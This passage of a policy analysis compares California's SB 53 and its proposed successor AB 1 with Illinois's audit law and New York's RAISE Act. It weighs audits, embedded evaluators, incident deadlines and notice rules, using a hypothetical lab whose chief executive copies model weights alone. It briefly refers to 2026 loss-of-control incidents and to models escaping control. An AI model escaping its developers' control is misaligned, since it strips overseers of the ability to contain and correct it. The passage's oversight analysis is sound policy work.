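California nearly required audits first. In July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, amended SB 53 to require yearly third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own protocols. In its analysis that month, the committee presented the requirement as a way to carry out the recommendations of the governor's working group (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

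The audits would not have begun until 2030, because the committee wanted to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Later amendments removed the audit requirement before the final votes. New York negotiators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

Even the stronger California draft would therefore have left Larkfield without an audit from 2027 through 2029. Illinois is starting audits two years earlier than California had planned, so it will be the first state to find out whether there are enough competent auditors.

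### The case for checking

Because SB 53 has no system for checking compliance, Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the state to act only in "fairly egregious cases". The organization quotes the governor's working group, which pointed to the tobacco industry as proof that companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available.

California's first big case fits that prediction. On 15 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over that year's cybersecurity incidents. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claim that OpenAI misled the public resembles what SB 53's false-statement clause prohibits, but California's older consumer laws also cover deception.

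The lawsuit makes the threat of state enforcement more credible, but it followed a cyberattack that the victim had made public and OpenAI had admitted. If an executive copied model weights to a private server, there would be no outside victim to complain, so someone would have to check the logs to find the breach.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants minimum standards as well as audits, because an auditor can confirm only that a company kept its promises, however weak they were. It also wants an agency with the power to act in an emergency, since SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk even after identifying one.

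### The case against mandatory audits

Trade groups warned that Illinois's audits would create liability problems, leave auditors without clear standards and hamper open-source work, according to Particle News. The complaint about standards is the strongest. Accountants can check a balance sheet against rules that took decades to develop, but no equivalent exists for "appropriate access controls", so two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company had complied. The open-source complaint is weaker, because the audit duty falls only on large developers.

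Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported for CalMatters that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. One pitfall is a conflict of interest, as at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts while earning more from advising the company than from auditing it. Under SB 315 the developer hires its own auditor, and a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but independence will be hard to maintain in a small auditing industry with a handful of very rich clients.

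Audits can also make security worse. An auditor who reads access logs and control plans learns how to get at the model weights, and becomes another insider whom a foreign state could bribe or impersonate. A company can limit this risk by having auditors read logs on its premises and giving them no access to the weights, which they don't need in order to check whether two officers approved a copy.

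Audits give a company another reason to keep its framework vague. New York's law requires detail, which works against that incentive, so the two laws might work better together than alone.

These objections are mostly reasons to design audits carefully. The lack of standards justifies starting with narrow, factual checks, and a two-person approval rule is among the easiest security rules to check.

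### California's AB 1

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act would amend and rename SB 53. In her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Bauer-Kahan argues that companies voluntarily reported much of what the public knows about the year's loss-of-control incidents, and that accountability can't depend on their willingness to share information.

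The bill would make several changes to the present act:

- Large developers would have "state-assigned embedded evaluators".
- Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them.
- Reportable incidents would include loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. The deadline would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
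- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.
- Whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

The bill would also cover more companies. The computing threshold for a frontier model would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026). A frontier developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, a return to the kind of spending test in New York's June 2025 bill.

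#### What an embedded evaluator could catch

Because the state would assign the evaluator, Larkfield could not choose its own or replace one who asked awkward questions, which removes the main conflict of interest in the Illinois model. An evaluator who works inside the company all year might also notice within days that someone had bypassed the two-officer rule, while an annual auditor might take months.

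What an evaluator can catch depends on what the state lets them see. An evaluator with access to the access logs and internal security manuals could catch the chief executive ignoring the rule or replacing the two security officers with her own aides, a change that would never appear in the published framework. An evaluator who only tests models for dangerous capabilities would miss both. Bauer-Kahan promises "independent oversight" in her summary but doesn't list the records an evaluator could see, so the access clauses deserve close attention as the bill moves through committee.

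The summary also lists no duty to notify the state, the public or the evaluator before a company weakens a safeguard. Without a legal notice requirement, an evaluator might still hear of a planned change through meetings or colleagues and warn the emergency office before the weights left the company, but that would depend on luck and good relations.

AB 1 might somewhat limit a company's freedom to rewrite its framework. Bauer-Kahan's office describes the bill as adding "substantive requirements" to SB 53's transparency rules, and a company could not delete the duty to assess a model before internal use. Larkfield could no longer leave its quarterly summary empty by assessing nothing. But assessing a model's dangers is different from protecting its weights, and the office's summary of the bill mentions no minimum standard for who may approve a copy of them.

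The new emergency powers have a similar limit. If an unapproved copy counted as a critical safety incident, the office might order Larkfield to contain it, which could mean deleting the copy. But as the summary describes it, the expanded definition of such an incident is about models that escape control, and the chief executive still controls her copy.

#### Its prospects

Mowshowitz strongly endorses AB 1, saying it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", though he expects the bill's technical problems to need fixing. He also expects critics to call it regulatory capture that protects big laboratories from competition, and answers that its meaningful restrictions apply only to those laboratories. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, Bonta and his department are among the sponsors, and some OpenAI employees have praised the bill.

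The politics have changed since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Both he and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI safety measures, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The companion bill, SB 27, would restrict how fast laboratories can use AI to improve AI. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes it as setting "speed limits". The bill would not directly close any of Larkfield's three gaps.

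AB 1 still has to pass both houses, and late amendments could weaken it as they weakened SB 53. If the legislature passes it in 2027 in the ordinary way, it would take effect on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins. A federal ban on state laws about AI development would block both the bill and the audit duty.

#### Notice before the change

Late disclosure is the simplest gap to close and has attracted the least attention. An amendment to AB 1 could require a developer to publish any loosening of its access rules, or at least report it to the state in confidence, ten days before the change takes effect. New York's regulator may be able to impose a similar requirement by rule, but California's legislature clearly has the authority to do so.

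The waiting period should apply only to changes that loosen a control, so Larkfield could still tighten security overnight in an emergency. The chief executive would have to wait ten days before she could approve a copy alone, and the board, the engineers and a state evaluator could use that time to try to stop her.
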